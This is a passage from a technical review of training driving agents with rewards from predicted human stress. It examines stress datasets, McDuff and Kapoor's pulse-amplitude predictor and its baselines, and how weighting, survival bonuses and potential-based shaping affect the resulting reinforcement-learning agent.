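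The method of analysis probably made the van's effect easier to detect than that of sudden events, because Avramidis and colleagues averaged the signals over 20-second windows, which can hide a short fright but not lasting irritation. This may also explain why their results differ from those of Shi and colleagues, who found that sudden braking did set off skin conductance responses. Pulse amplitude, one of the 23 measures Avramidis and colleagues used, did not change significantly after the events. This is discouraging for the founding study's choice of signal, though the long windows could have hidden a brief narrowing like the one McDuff and Kapoor recorded.

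Slow drift in the signals was a larger problem. When the researchers used the first minute of driving as the baseline, the drift caused their model to rate the final recovery period as more stressful than the period with the crashes, even though nothing stressful happened during recovery. As with the Delft recordings, anyone using such data would have to remove this drift first.

Researchers can download the dataset from IEEE DataPort. Avramidis and colleagues describe the bodily signals and the vehicle's speed, steering and pedals, but do not mention a recording of the driver's view.

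In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) recorded passengers instead of drivers. Thirty-one people, aged 18 to 66, each took two simulated rides of about 12 minutes in a fully self-driving car. The rides included a pedestrian and an animal crossing the road, a truck overtaking unexpectedly, and heavy rain with fog. Participants pressed a lever harder the less comfortable they felt, and rated their trust in the car after each event.

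The dataset is public, but its physiological data are weak. A wearable sensor supplied heart rate once a second, without the pulse wave needed to measure amplitude, and no sensor measured skin conductance. Bhalla and colleagues then matched every signal to the lever's 300 readings a second, which added rows to the heart-rate data but no information. Two of the 15 events were podcasts, one funny and one sad, and a network given only images of the road could not link changes in the passenger's heart rate to them.

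They do not list road video among the data, but they logged the car's speed and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles 120 times a second. A researcher could train a predictor on those numbers instead of images, as long as the agent received the same numbers. The lever readings might be a better target than heart rate, but they record a deliberate judgement, so using them would bring the method closer to learning from human feedback.

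### New recordings from the road

*PhysDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains video and pulse-wave recordings of 48 drivers. The cameras film the driver so that software can estimate the pulse without touching the skin. The dataset could help researchers record future drivers without finger sensors, but it lacks the road scenes that a stress predictor needs.

Martins de Castro, Silva and colleagues (2026) recorded seven drivers on a 34.2 km route in Brasília during the morning rush hour for *Dataset of physiological signals in the use of advanced driver assistance systems*. They measured skin conductance on the fingers and noted whenever the car's lane-keeping or collision-warning system activated. The collision warnings are useful because they mark moments when the car's sensors detected a hazard. However, the published files contain no video, and the researchers warn of slight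 delays between the bodily signals and the vehicle data.

Zhuang and colleagues did pair a driving scene with a bodily response in a simulator, but theirs was a brain signal.

### Staged crashes or real consequences

In a simulator, researchers can show every volunteer the same crash without hurting anyone. They can also recruit many people. *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* covers 341 people in six simulator experiments, while the road studies described here had between 4 and 48.

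A staged crash is good training data for a stress reward only if drivers can see the danger coming. *Driving-Related Cognitive Abilities Prediction Based on Transformer's Multimodal Fusion Framework* describes a simulated crash in which the driver's car suddenly accelerated at a junction and hit another vehicle. Salah Taamneh and colleagues recorded 68 people experiencing it. The crash is an effective way to startle drivers, but a fault in the car caused it, and the images before it show an ordinary wait at a traffic light. A predictor given only images of the road could not learn from them how to avoid the crash.

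Volunteers in a simulator also know that they are safe. Avramidis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could not reproduce the consequences of real driving or the full range of people's arousal. Stress in the simulator is likely to differ most from stress on the road for the worst hazards, where a strong signal is most important for the stress reward.

Researchers who record drivers on real roads take care to avoid danger, which leaves fewer difficult moments in the data. Healey and Picard told their drivers to obey the speed limit and chose times of day when highway traffic was light. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues had a co-pilot watch the road, and they paused the experiment if conditions looked dangerous. Cleaning the data can remove more of the difficult moments, because drivers are most likely to dislodge a sensor when they brake hard or swerve. Martins de Castro and colleagues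 kept only stretches in which the electrodes stayed in contact, and they caution that the discarded parts may include more movement.

Road recordings are therefore better suited to comparing everyday scenes, such as a clear highway and a crowded street, than to teaching a network what comes before a crash. They also look different from the rendered images a simulated agent receives. It would make sense to train a predictor on simulator recordings that include visible hazards, then use road recordings to check that it ranks ordinary scenes sensibly.

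Consent may explain some of the missing video, though Healey and Picard do not give it as a reason. Their drivers had to consent to the recording of video and bodily signals, but that consent did not necessarily cover publication. In *A Multimodal Virtual Reality Data Acquisition Platform and Dataset* (2025), participants agreed to open sharing of data that did not identify them, and used a separate box to indicate whether researchers could record them on audio or video. Martins de Castro and colleagues obtained written consent and left identifying information out of their release. They did not submit the study to an ethics committee, reasoning that it only observed people driving normally.

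The table compares the main datasets on the requirements for training a stress predictor.

| Dataset | People | Pulse or skin conductance | Road video | Dangerous moments | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, McDuff and Kapoor | 4 drivers, 85 minutes | Finger pulse | Yes, but no public release mentioned | Wall collisions, number not reported | One clock for video and pulse |
| AffectiveROAD, Bustos and colleagues | 9 drivers, 13 drives | Both, at the wrist | Yes, but not in the public download | Ordinary traffic | Video synchronized with the stress label |
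| Boston, Healey and Picard | 9 drivers, 27 drives | Skin conductance | Yes, but not in the public download | Ordinary traffic | Clocks not aligned to within a few seconds |
| Staged stressors, Avramidis and colleagues | 31 drivers, 44 sessions | Both | None described | Staged crashes, explosions and sudden braking | Known event times |
| TRUCE-AV, Bhalla and colleagues | 31 passengers, two rides each | Heart rate only | None described, but vehicle positions logged | Staged hazards | Shared system timestamps |
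| PhysDrive, Wang and colleagues | 48 drivers | Pulse | Cameras film the driver | Ordinary driving | Synchronized |
| Brasília, Martins de Castro and colleagues | 7 drivers | Skin conductance | None listed | Rush-hour traffic, with collision warnings noted | Slight delays between body and vehicle data |

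## Predicting the stress response from the driving scene

McDuff and Kapoor trained networks to predict a driver's pulse amplitude from the simulator's images, and the errors they report look small. They compare the networks with an undefined "random" baseline, so it is unclear whether all of the networks did better than a constant guess. No one has clearly shown that a network can predict a driver's pulse or skin conductance from the road alone when that driver supplied none of its training data.

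### From one image to one number

The simulator produced images of 256 by 144 pixels. McDuff and Kapoor shrank each one to 84 by 84, about a fifth as many pixels, removed the colour and subtracted the mean pixel value of the training images. A nearby wall is still obvious at this size, but a distant pedestrian could be only a few grey pixels.

Seven convolutional layers then process the image in turn. Each layer slides small filters across its input and records how well each patch matches them. Early layers can respond to edges, and later ones to larger shapes, such as the corner where two walls meet. After the second, fourth and seventh layers, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A dense layer of 128 units then combines information from the whole image, and a final unit outputs the predicted pulse amplitude. This final unit is linear, so its output can fall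 outside the range 0 to 1, although all the training values lie within it.

Training adjusts the network to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

L = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the measured pulse amplitude for frame i, ŷᵢ is the network's prediction and n is the number of frames. McDuff and Kapoor trained the network on random batches of 128 frames, with 50 passes through the training set. To make the network less likely to memorise particular frames, they randomly switched off half of the units after the seventh layer during training (dropout).

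Because the errors are squared, the network gets the lowest error on similar images with different pulse amplitudes by predicting their average, so a rare fright has little effect on the prediction. Suppose a driver approaches much the same corner ten times, with an amplitude of 0.6 on nine occasions and 0.1 on the tenth, when the car nearly hits the wall. If the ten images look alike, the best prediction for all of them is 0.55. The network can predict a lower amplitude for the tenth approach only if something in the image distinguishes it from the others.

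McDuff and Kapoor trained five networks, one for each of the four drivers and one for all four together. They used the first 75% of the frames for training and the last 25% for testing. For a single driver, the test covers the final five or six minutes of the drive, or roughly 360 to 450 heartbeats at 75 beats per minute. Splitting the frames by time is sounder than picking test frames at random. Neighbouring frames are a twentieth of a second apart, so a random selection would put near-copies of the training images in the test.

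### Are the errors small?

McDuff and Kapoor report the root mean square error, which is on the same scale as the pulse amplitude, so an error of 0.1 means predictions are typically off by about a tenth of the driver's full range. On the test frames, the error was 0.189, 0.100, 0.102 and 0.116 for the four drivers, and 0.115 for the combined network.

These numbers mean little without knowing how much the pulse amplitude varied. If it stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for the whole test, a program that ignored the image and always answered 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.1. McDuff and Kapoor do report that the networks for the four drivers improved on a random guess by 0.150, 0.270, 0.234 and 0.194, and the combined network by 0.210. If these gains are simple differences, adding each one to the network's error gives the error of the random guess, which for driver 1 is 0.189 + 0.150 = 0.339.

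Always predicting the same value is a fairer baseline than random guessing, which is very weak. The published figures are enough to calculate how well a constant prediction would have done, but the result depends on how McDuff and Kapoor generated their random guesses.

One possibility is that they drew each guess evenly from the range 0 to 1. The squared error of such guesses has two parts, the variance of the guesses themselves, which is 1/12, and the squared error of always answering 0.5:

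(random error)² = 1/12 + (error of always answering 0.5)²

For driver 1, this gives 0.115 − 0.083 = 0.032, and the square root is about 0.178. The network's error was 0.189, so always predicting 0.5 would have been slightly better. The same is true for driver 4, where always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.113 and the network's error was 0.116.

Alternatively, they may have shuffled the true amplitudes and used those as guesses. The average squared difference between two values drawn independently from the same set is twice the variance of the set, so:

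(random error)² = 2 × (error of always answering the mean)²

In this case, a constant prediction would have an error of 0.240 for driver 1 and 0.219 for driver 4, and the network's error is clearly lower.

| Network | Its error | Gain over "random" | Error of the random guess | Always answering 0.5, if guesses were evenly spread | Always answering the mean, if guesses were shuffled true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
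| Driver 1 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.339 | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| Driver 2 | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.370 | 0.231 | 0.262 |
| Driver 3 | 0.102 | 0.234 | 0.336 | 0.172 | 0.238 |
| Driver 4 | 0.116 | 0.194 | 0.310 | 0.113 | 0.219 |
| All four | 0.115 | 0.210 | 0.325 | 0.149 | 0.230 |

McDuff and Kapoor do not say which method they used, but evenly spread guesses seem somewhat more likely than shuffled values. If they shuffled the values, the standard deviation of the pulse amplitude would have to be between 0.22 and 0.26 for every driver. That would be surprisingly close to 0.29, the standard deviation of values spread perfectly evenly from 0 to 1, given that the two most extreme beats of the session probably set the ends of the scale.

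The networks for drivers 2 and 3 beat the constant in both cases, but even their margins could be misleading. Always answering 0.5 gives a large error if a driver's average pulse amplitude was far from 0.5, even if the amplitude varied little around that average. If driver 2's amplitude averaged 0.7 during the test, always answering 0.7 would have an error of about 0.116, close to the network's 0.100. Most of the network's advantage would then come from having learned the driver's usual level, which doesn't indicate how dangerous a scene is.

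A correlation between predicted and measured amplitude would largely show whether the network does more than predict a constant, because a constant cannot correlate with the measurements. It would also be a better measure of whether the predictions could serve as a reward. An agent choosing between two ways round a corner depends on the difference between their scores, and a network whose predictions are all 0.15 too high still gets that difference right.

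McDuff and Kapoor show simulator images sorted by predicted amplitude instead of reporting a correlation. The lowest predicted amplitudes, which indicate the most stress, occurred when the car was driving close to walls or turning in tight spaces. This is encouraging because the network learned this pattern without labels for walls or distances. But a few sorted images are only examples of what the network can do, and they don't measure how often it does so.

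The uncertainty matters most for driver 1, because McDuff and Kapoor's reported driving experiments used that driver's network, which had the largest error. They add that the other networks gave similar results. An agent could benefit even if driver 1's network predicted the driver's pulse no better than a constant, because a score that falls near walls is useful to a car in a maze whether or not it matches the driver's pulse. The agent's success would then be evidence for rewarding distance from walls, but only weak evidence for rewarding predicted stress.

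### What a single frame leaves out

The network receives a single still image and not the car's speed, so a wall three metres ahead gets the same score whether the car is approaching it slowly or quickly. Blur could reveal some motion in a real camera's pictures, though probably little of it would be visible at 84 by 84 pixels. Giving the network several consecutive frames would be an easy fix.

McDuff and Kapoor do not describe correcting for the delay in the body's response, so the network may have learned to associate stress with the view after a swerve. This may do limited harm in a maze, because a car that has just avoided one wall is often close to another.

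The test data also resemble the training data more than data from a new drive would. The last quarter of the drive has the same driver, the same maze and the same sensor on the same finger, and a driver looking for the exit may return to corridors that appeared in the training frames. McDuff and Kapoor also scaled the amplitudes across the entire recording, including the test minutes, which leaked a little information from the test data into the training data.

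Slow changes during the session, by contrast, make the test harder. If a driver relaxes or their hands warm up, the pulse amplitude in the last five minutes will be higher than a network would predict from the pictures alone. This could explain part of driver 1's result. All the networks had errors below 0.1 on their training frames, so driver 1's error roughly doubled in the test, while the errors for drivers 2 and 3 stayed near 0.1. Reported stress does not explain the difference, because drivers 1 and 2 both answered "a lot" when asked how stressful they found the task.

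### Testing on new drivers

Bustos and colleagues carried out the most informative test on new drivers, using the road videos from AffectiveROAD. They trained a network on six drivers, used two more to check progress during training and tested it on the ninth, then repeated this until each driver had been the test case. The network classified stress as low, medium or high. They balanced the test sets across the three classes, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time.

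Bustos and colleagues compared three ways of using the video. In the simplest, existing software assigns every pixel to one of 66 categories, such as road, car or person, and a conventional classifier receives only the fraction of the picture that each category covers. The second gives a whole frame to VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on a large photo collection to recognise types of places. The researchers trained only its last block of convolutional layers and some new layers added on top. The third divides a stretch of video into eight equal parts, runs the same kind of network on the first frame of each part and averages the eight results.

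| Input | Average accuracy | Lowest driver | Highest driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered by each kind of object | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Single frame | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Video | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

A model given only the proportions of the image that are road, sky, building or truck, without their positions, reaches an accuracy of 0.64. Using the full image adds 0.04, and using video instead of a single frame adds another 0.04. Nearly half of the gain from video comes from one driver, for whom accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.87. For two of the nine drivers, the single frame was slightly better.

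The video network was most accurate with 20-second clips. Bustos and colleagues suggest that shorter clips contain too little context, while in longer ones the eight frames are too far apart. They do not say whether they chose this length using the validation drivers. If they used the test drivers instead, the 0.72 is slightly too high.

Information about speed and movement is unlikely to explain the improvement from using video. In a 20-second clip, the eight frames are 2.5 seconds apart, and averaging the results discards their order, so the network would give the same answer if the clip ran backwards. Several frames probably help because they represent the surroundings more reliably than one, which might happen to show the back of a bus. That suits a stress rating that changes slowly, but an agent that has to steer several times a second needs a signal that identifies which moment was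 dangerous.

Much of the network's accuracy may come from recognising the type of road. Tunnels, guard rails and bridges were over-represented in medium-stress images, which came mainly from the highway, and motorcycles, bicycles and large vehicles in high-stress images from the city. Low-stress images often came from car parks and the slow area around them. A program given only whether the car was parked, on a highway or in the city might do well on the same test, but Bustos and colleagues do not report such a baseline. The network's mistakes are consistent with this explanation, because it mostly confused medium with high stress and rarely mistook either for low.

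All nine people also drove the same route around Tunis, so the test shows that stress ratings can transfer to new people, but it doesn't show that they transfer to new roads. Before the network was tested on a new driver, it had already trained on six drives through the same streets. It could have learned that a particular junction has a high rating without learning what makes junctions stressful. The observer's way of judging those streets may also explain part of the transfer between drivers.

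Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their 2026 system. They describe its predictor of brain responses as specific to the scenario it was trained on, and the study covers only two scenarios.

Problems with the labels may explain the three lowest driver accuracies in the Tunis test. Two drivers, at 0.60 and 0.66, may have confused two drives when they corrected their ratings. The third, at 0.68, had lived abroad for years, and Bustos and colleagues wonder whether this person judged stress by a different cultural standard. They say that data from nine drivers is not enough to confirm these explanations.

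AffectiveROAD includes skin conductance and heart rate, but Bustos and colleagues chose to predict the corrected rating, which they considered cleaner. They do not elaborate, but the rating used nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 for every driver, whereas skin conductance also varies with heat and hand movement. A model predicting it from video would have to treat those effects as noise and would almost certainly be less accurate. Choosing the rating gave the experiment a less noisy target, but left open whether a network can predict a new driver's bodily response.

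### Skin conductance and heart rate

No published study appears to have trained a network to predict a driver's skin conductance from the road scene, even though the signal is widely used. Several studies have addressed related problems.

The closest study is *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, by van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025). Thirty-two people sat in a simulator on a moving platform that recreated part of a real test drive. The car took a right-hand corner and braked for a stop sign, in a calm or a dynamic style, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Throughout the ride, the passengers turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10.

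The researchers then trained a network to predict the position of the knob. It received five seconds of data at a time, which could include the car's acceleration, the passenger's skin conductance and the time to collision, meaning the distance to the pedestrian divided by the speed of approach. Skin conductance is an input to this network, so it has to be measured with electrodes during the ride. A stress predictor instead has to output the bodily response when no human is present.

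| Input to the network | Average error on test data, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 1.33 |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 |
| Acceleration and skin conductance | 1.35 |
| Acceleration, skin conductance and time to collision | 1.43 |

Adding skin conductance to acceleration did not reduce the average error, but it raised the share of predictions within the researchers' margin of error from 63% to 65%. In a separate check, van Elburg and colleagues left out one passenger at a time and predicted that person's ratings. Predictions from skin conductance alone correlated positively with the ratings of all 14 passengers in the check, and significantly for 11. Predictions from acceleration alone correlated much more strongly, and significantly for all 14.

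The researchers point out that acceleration had an unfair advantage. The car moved identically each time it repeated a driving style, so the network could use acceleration to identify the moment in the ride and output the other passengers' average rating for it. This would fail on a new road. Skin conductance varied from person to person, so the network couldn't use it in the same way, which makes the weaker result from skin conductance more meaningful.

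When the car drove calmly, the pedestrian made no significant difference to passengers' comfort. In the dynamic style, comfort dropped about twice as much with a pedestrian as without, although the car braked identically. Passengers were evidently responding to what would happen if the car failed to stop. Acceleration alone is therefore not enough to predict this reaction, and a network needs the image to detect the pedestrian as well as data on the car's motion.

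The experiment also tested facial expressions, which would be a convenient label because recording them takes only a webcam. Van Elburg (2024) expected them to improve the prediction of each passenger's comfort in *Comfort Assessment in Automated Vehicles*, the thesis behind the paper. But 15 of the 24 passengers whose faces the researchers analysed showed no detectable reaction, even when the car braked hard for the pedestrian. Eight of the other nine looked happy, possibly from relief, so a stress predictor trained on these faces might rate a near-collision as mildly pleasant.

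Other researchers estimate arousal without electrodes by pointing a sensor at the person. In *Video-based sympathetic arousal assessment via peripheral blood flow estimation*, Braun, McDuff and colleagues (2023) used video of the face or hand from 21 people. *Towards In-Vehicle Non-Contact Estimation of EDA-Based Arousal with LiDAR* describes a similar attempt with a laser scanner. These methods require measurements of a person, so they cannot score the scenes that a simulated agent reaches.

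Studies have examined which driving scenes are associated with a heart rate reaction, but not how well a network can predict it. *How are Drivers' Stress Levels and Emotions Associated with the Driving Context?* (2022) used in-car cameras during ordinary driving to identify what was on the road when the driver's heart rate rose abruptly. The largest rises occurred around trucks and buses, and abrupt changes were less common at higher speeds. The link with speed would mislead a network that treated high speed as a sign of safety, because drivers tend to go fast where the road is clear.

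Some causes of stress are also out of the camera's view. *The Impact of Surrounding Road Objects and Conditions* (2022) describes earlier work by Tavakoli and colleagues, who found that drivers had lower heart rates in clear weather than in rain, on highways than in cities, and with a passenger than alone. A forward-facing camera can capture the weather and the type of road, but a network can't learn to detect a passenger from images of the road.

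### One network for everyone or one for each driver

McDuff and Kapoor's combined network might already include a test on a new driver, depending on how they divided its data. They say they used the first 75% of the frames in each case for training. If they cut each recording at 75% and pooled the pieces, the training and test sets both include all four drivers. But if they first joined the recordings in the order in which the paper lists the drivers, the last quarter of the frames would come entirely from driver 4, and the training set would include only the first 27 seconds of that drive. The error of 0.115 would then be for an almost unseen driver, and as good as the 0.116 from driver 4's own network.

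The baseline figures fit the second reading slightly better. If the four drivers' test quarters were pooled, a random guess should have an error of about 0.34 or more, but the combined network's figures imply a random-guess error of 0.325. This is thin evidence, and McDuff and Kapoor do not claim to have tested on a new driver. They argue that performance generalized across participants, on the grounds that the driving results were similar whichever driver's network supplied the reward. That similarity shows that the method does not depend on one unusual driver, but not that a network trained on one person can predict another person's pulse.

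Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues found that models based on bodily signals can transfer poorly between people. They trained networks to classify a driver's awareness from wristband signals. Networks trained on one man were right only 41% to 64% of the time for the other three. Training on three men and testing on the fourth did not help, with accuracies of 45% to 58%. For one man, adding data from two other drivers to his own lowered accuracy from 95% to 87%.

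These results probably exaggerate the differences between people, partly because the windows overlap and partly because each man took part in a single intensive session. Testing on another driver therefore also meant testing on another session, perhaps with a looser wristband or a warmer car. Accuracy on new drivers was still well above the 25% expected from guessing among four levels, so some of the pattern is common to all the drivers. The laser-scanner study had the same difficulty. Its accuracy was high when the researchers divided the data at random, but the model had trouble with people who were not in the training data.

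Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues' network takes bodily signals as input, so an unfamiliar driver produces unfamiliar input. McDuff and Kapoor's stress predictor takes a picture, which is the same whoever is driving, so the differences between drivers appear in the stress responses it learns to predict. If one driver tenses up on ramps and another in narrow corridors, a network trained on both predicts moderate stress in each place. Rescaling every recording from 0 to 1 makes the drivers' responses equally large, but they still occur in different places.

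This averaging may be an advantage for training an agent. Adding more drivers dilutes one person's dislike of ramps but preserves the low score of a hazard that alarms everyone. A network trained on a single driver keeps that driver's quirks, and the driving runs that McDuff and Kapoor report relied on the pulse of one 31-year-old man. Averaging over only four drivers does not remove much of this individual variation, and nobody has established how many drivers would be enough.

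Personal networks make more sense when the aim is to suit a particular passenger. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with a general model and adapting it as data from the user accumulates. A stress predictor could be adapted the same way, using a few recorded rides to adjust its final layers. The driving agent would then be rewarded for keeping that passenger calm, so it would drive faster for someone who is never frightened, whether or not that was safe.

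McDuff and Kapoor's existing recordings would allow a much better test of the predictor than the one they published. Someone with access to them could train on three drivers and predict the fourth, repeat this for each driver, and report the correlation alongside the error of a baseline that always predicts the same value. Shifting the pulse back by different delays would show how much the timing matters, and adding the car's speed, if the simulator logged it, would show how much information a still image lacks.

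## Turning predicted stress into a reward

McDuff and Kapoor combined the stress reward with the extrinsic reward in a weighted sum:

total reward = λ × extrinsic reward + (1 − λ) × stress reward

The reward weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent is an ordinary deep Q-network and the predictor has no effect. At λ = 0 the agent receives only the stress reward. McDuff and Kapoor chose the weighted sum for simplicity, but they note that a designer could combine the two rewards in a more complicated way, for example with another neural network.

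### Choosing the weight

Suppose an agent can drive at half speed along an open road or at full speed through a tight gap. Its extrinsic reward is its speed on a scale from 0 to 1, so it earns 0.5 on the open road and 1.0 in the gap. The stress reward is 0.8 on the open road and 0.3 in the gap. With λ = 0.25, the agent earns 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.725 per step on the open road.

| λ | Open road at half speed | Tight gap at full speed | Higher reward |
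|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.475 | Open road |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.825 | Tight gap |

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so only the ratio between the two weights matters. A point of predicted calm counts as much as three points of extrinsic reward at λ = 0.25, and as much as a third of a point at λ = 0.75.

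The weights describe the actual mix of rewards only if both rewards are of similar size. In one of McDuff and Kapoor's tasks, the extrinsic reward is the car's distance from the origin. If they measured this in metres without rescaling it, then at λ = 0.25 a car 40 metres away would earn 10 points per step from distance and at most about 0.75 from predicted calm. They give no units, but they say the best λ varied between tasks because the rewards differed, so a value that works well for one task is a poor guide to the next.

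### In what sense the agent is risk-averse

McDuff and Kapoor describe the agent as risk-averse when λ is low, but the agent still maximises expected reward, as it would without the predictor. In economics and much of reinforcement learning, risk aversion means giving up some average reward to avoid bad outcomes.

Suppose one route always earns 50 points, while another earns 100 points 90% of the time and loses 300 the other 10%. The second route averages 60 points, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. Some methods instead maximise the average of the worst outcomes, called conditional value at risk. For the worst 10% of outcomes, that average is 50 on the first route and −300 on the second, so an agent using such a method takes the first.

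A stress reward can lead to the same choice by changing the points. If the second route runs close to walls, it might earn only 5 points of stress reward over the whole trip, while the first earns 25. The second route then totals 65 points and the first 75, so an agent that simply maximises the average takes the first, safer route.

The stress reward makes an agent cautious only about dangers that affect the predictor's score. Ice that is invisible in the image does not change the stress reward, however often cars crash on it. A method based on the worst outcomes could learn to avoid the ice, but only after the agent has crashed there often enough. The stress reward can also make an agent avoid a narrow corridor that it always gets through safely.

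Lowering λ also reduces the collision penalty, because McDuff and Kapoor include it in the extrinsic reward. They set it at −10, so it shrinks to −2.5 at λ = 0.25 and disappears at λ = 0. Any extra caution at low λ must therefore come from the stress reward, though not necessarily from the predictor's ability to recognise danger.

### The survival bonus

Because pulse amplitude runs from 0 to 1, the agent usually receives some reward even in a frightening scene. McDuff and Kapoor describe a "negative reward" that begins well before a collision, but their formula subtracts nothing for stress. A crash ends the episode and cuts off all later rewards. This creates a survival bonus, an incentive to keep the episode going that arises whenever every step gives a positive reward.

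The bonus would exist even if the predictor ignored the image and always gave the same output, c. An agent that never crashed would collect a discounted total of:

(1 − λ) × c / (1 − γ)

With λ = 0.25, c = 0.6 and an illustrative discount factor of γ = 0.99, this bonus comes to 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.01 = 45 points, while the collision penalty is only 2.5 points. Delaying a crash by 100 steps would add 28.5 points. The bonus depends heavily on γ, but at γ = 0.9 it would still be 4.5 points, more than the penalty.

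Robot designers use this effect on purpose. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a robot earns a constant positive reward at each time step to discourage it from ending episodes early. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that a requirement to survive likewise adds a constant to the reward.

Positive extrinsic rewards also create a survival bonus, but in the speed task its size depends on how fast the car drives. An ordinary agent that earned 0.6 per step would lose 60 points of future reward by crashing, while one that drove slowly and earned 0.1 per step would lose only 10. A constant stress reward would add the full 45 points at any speed. In the goal-reaching task, the extrinsic reward is zero until the car arrives, so only the stress reward provides a steady reward before then.

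That ongoing reward can discourage the agent from reaching the goal. McDuff and Kapoor mention only collisions as ending an episode, but designers often end it at the goal as well. The goal is worth 10 points, or 2.5 at λ = 0.25. If reaching it ends the episode, an agent that could collect 45 points by driving around forever would score higher by avoiding the goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. It calls the opposite problem, which arises when rewards are negative, termination bias.

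Turning the stress reward into a penalty would cause termination bias. If the designer subtracted 1 from the predictor's output, a constant 0.6 would become −0.4, and an agent that drove forever would lose 30 points at λ = 0.25. A steady speed reward of 0.6 would recover only 15 of those points, so the agent would do better by crashing at once and losing 2.5.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) supports the idea that ending episodes can be enough to change behaviour. In one experiment, an expert could end an episode by triggering an emergency stop. The reward for these interventions was zero, but the agent still learned to avoid them, and its success at the task collapsed. The researchers fixed this by continuing to count the value of the next state after a stop, as if the episode had carried on. The same change would remove most of the survival bonus from a driving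 agent, leaving the collision penalty to discourage crashes.

A researcher could separate the effect of the survival bonus from that of the predictions' content by replacing the predictor's output with its average value and keeping everything else the same. If the agent avoided crashes just as well, recognising stressful scenes would have contributed nothing. A second control could use real predictor outputs from randomly chosen frames, which would keep their spread but remove their link to the scene. McDuff and Kapoor report neither control. Their comparison with a reward for distance from walls is the closest to one, because that reward is also never negative.

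The constant run would also capture any effect the constant has on the learning process. Where episodes do not end early, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that it can still disrupt learning. The constant greatly shifts all the value estimates, and in the algorithm studied, the resulting errors hindered improvements to the policy. That algorithm was not a deep Q-network, so the size of the effect on McDuff and Kapoor's agent is unknown.

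### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping gives an agent extra reward along the way so that it learns faster, but the agent may learn to collect this reward instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when this cannot happen in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Klassen (2016), in slides with the same title, quotes a well-known failure in which an agent on a simulated bicycle rode in circles to collect shaping reward.

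Ng and colleagues' solution starts with a potential, Φ, which is any fixed function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Over a whole journey, the amount it gains on arriving in each state cancels the amount it loses on leaving. If T is the number of steps, the discounted sum is:

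γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(first state) remains. The agent's actions don't affect that amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. If episodes end, the designer can still keep the best policy unchanged by setting the potential of every final state to zero, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

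Two steps of driving illustrate the difference from McDuff and Kapoor's formula. Suppose one car stays on the open road for both steps, while another enters the tight gap and comes back. With predicted calm as the potential, set at 0.8 for the road and 0.3 for the gap, both cars receive a discounted total of −0.016. The second car loses 0.503 on entering the gap and regains almost all of it on leaving. Under the direct stress reward, before weighting, the first car receives 1.592 and the second receives 1.092, because the second doesn't regain the 0.5 it lost in the gap.

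A direct stress reward rewards the agent for being in calm scenes, so its total depends on the route and the length of the episode. It therefore generally fails Ng and colleagues' condition. Even a constant output fails if crashes end the episode. To match a constant reward of 0.45 per step, the potential would have to be −45 in every ordinary state and zero after a crash. The formula would then give the agent 45 points for crashing, which would exactly cancel the survival bonus.

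A stress reward that fails the condition might still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular maze. Ng and colleagues showed only that no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) gives a general limit on the damage. The extra reward can change a policy's total by at most the largest extra reward per step divided by 1 − γ. For a stress reward between 0 and 1, with λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 75 points, which is too loose to be reassuring because driving at full speed forever earns only 25 points of weighted extrinsic reward.

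Ng and colleagues' guarantee that the best policy stays the same is useful if the extrinsic reward already describes good driving and predicted stress is there only to speed up learning. If the extrinsic reward covers only speed and avoiding collisions, however, the best policy may pass pedestrians at full speed with centimetres to spare. A designer who adds predicted stress to prevent this wants the best policy to change, and the guarantee would rule that out.

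In that second case, the designer could use the predictor as the potential. The agent would gain reward for moving to a calmer scene and lose it for moving to a more stressful one, with no survival bonus and no continuing reward for standing in an open space. McDuff and Kapoor did not test this version. Bahrpeyma describes a similar design by Müller and Kudenko (2026), who learn a potential from a vision-language model's preferences between images, but he has not verified their claim that the design preserves the best policy.

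Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for agents that store their estimates in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates. The predictor would in effect give the agent a first guess about which scenes are valuable, and experience would correct it. Neural networks do not follow this theory exactly. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment in which adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory it should make no difference.

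### Fading out the stress reward

McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the stress reward as training went on:

λ = 1 − 1/(episode number)

The table shows how the weights change, and includes the survival bonus for a constant output of 0.6 with γ = 0.99.

| Episode | Weight on stress reward | Collision penalty | Survival bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −5 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −7.5 | 15 |
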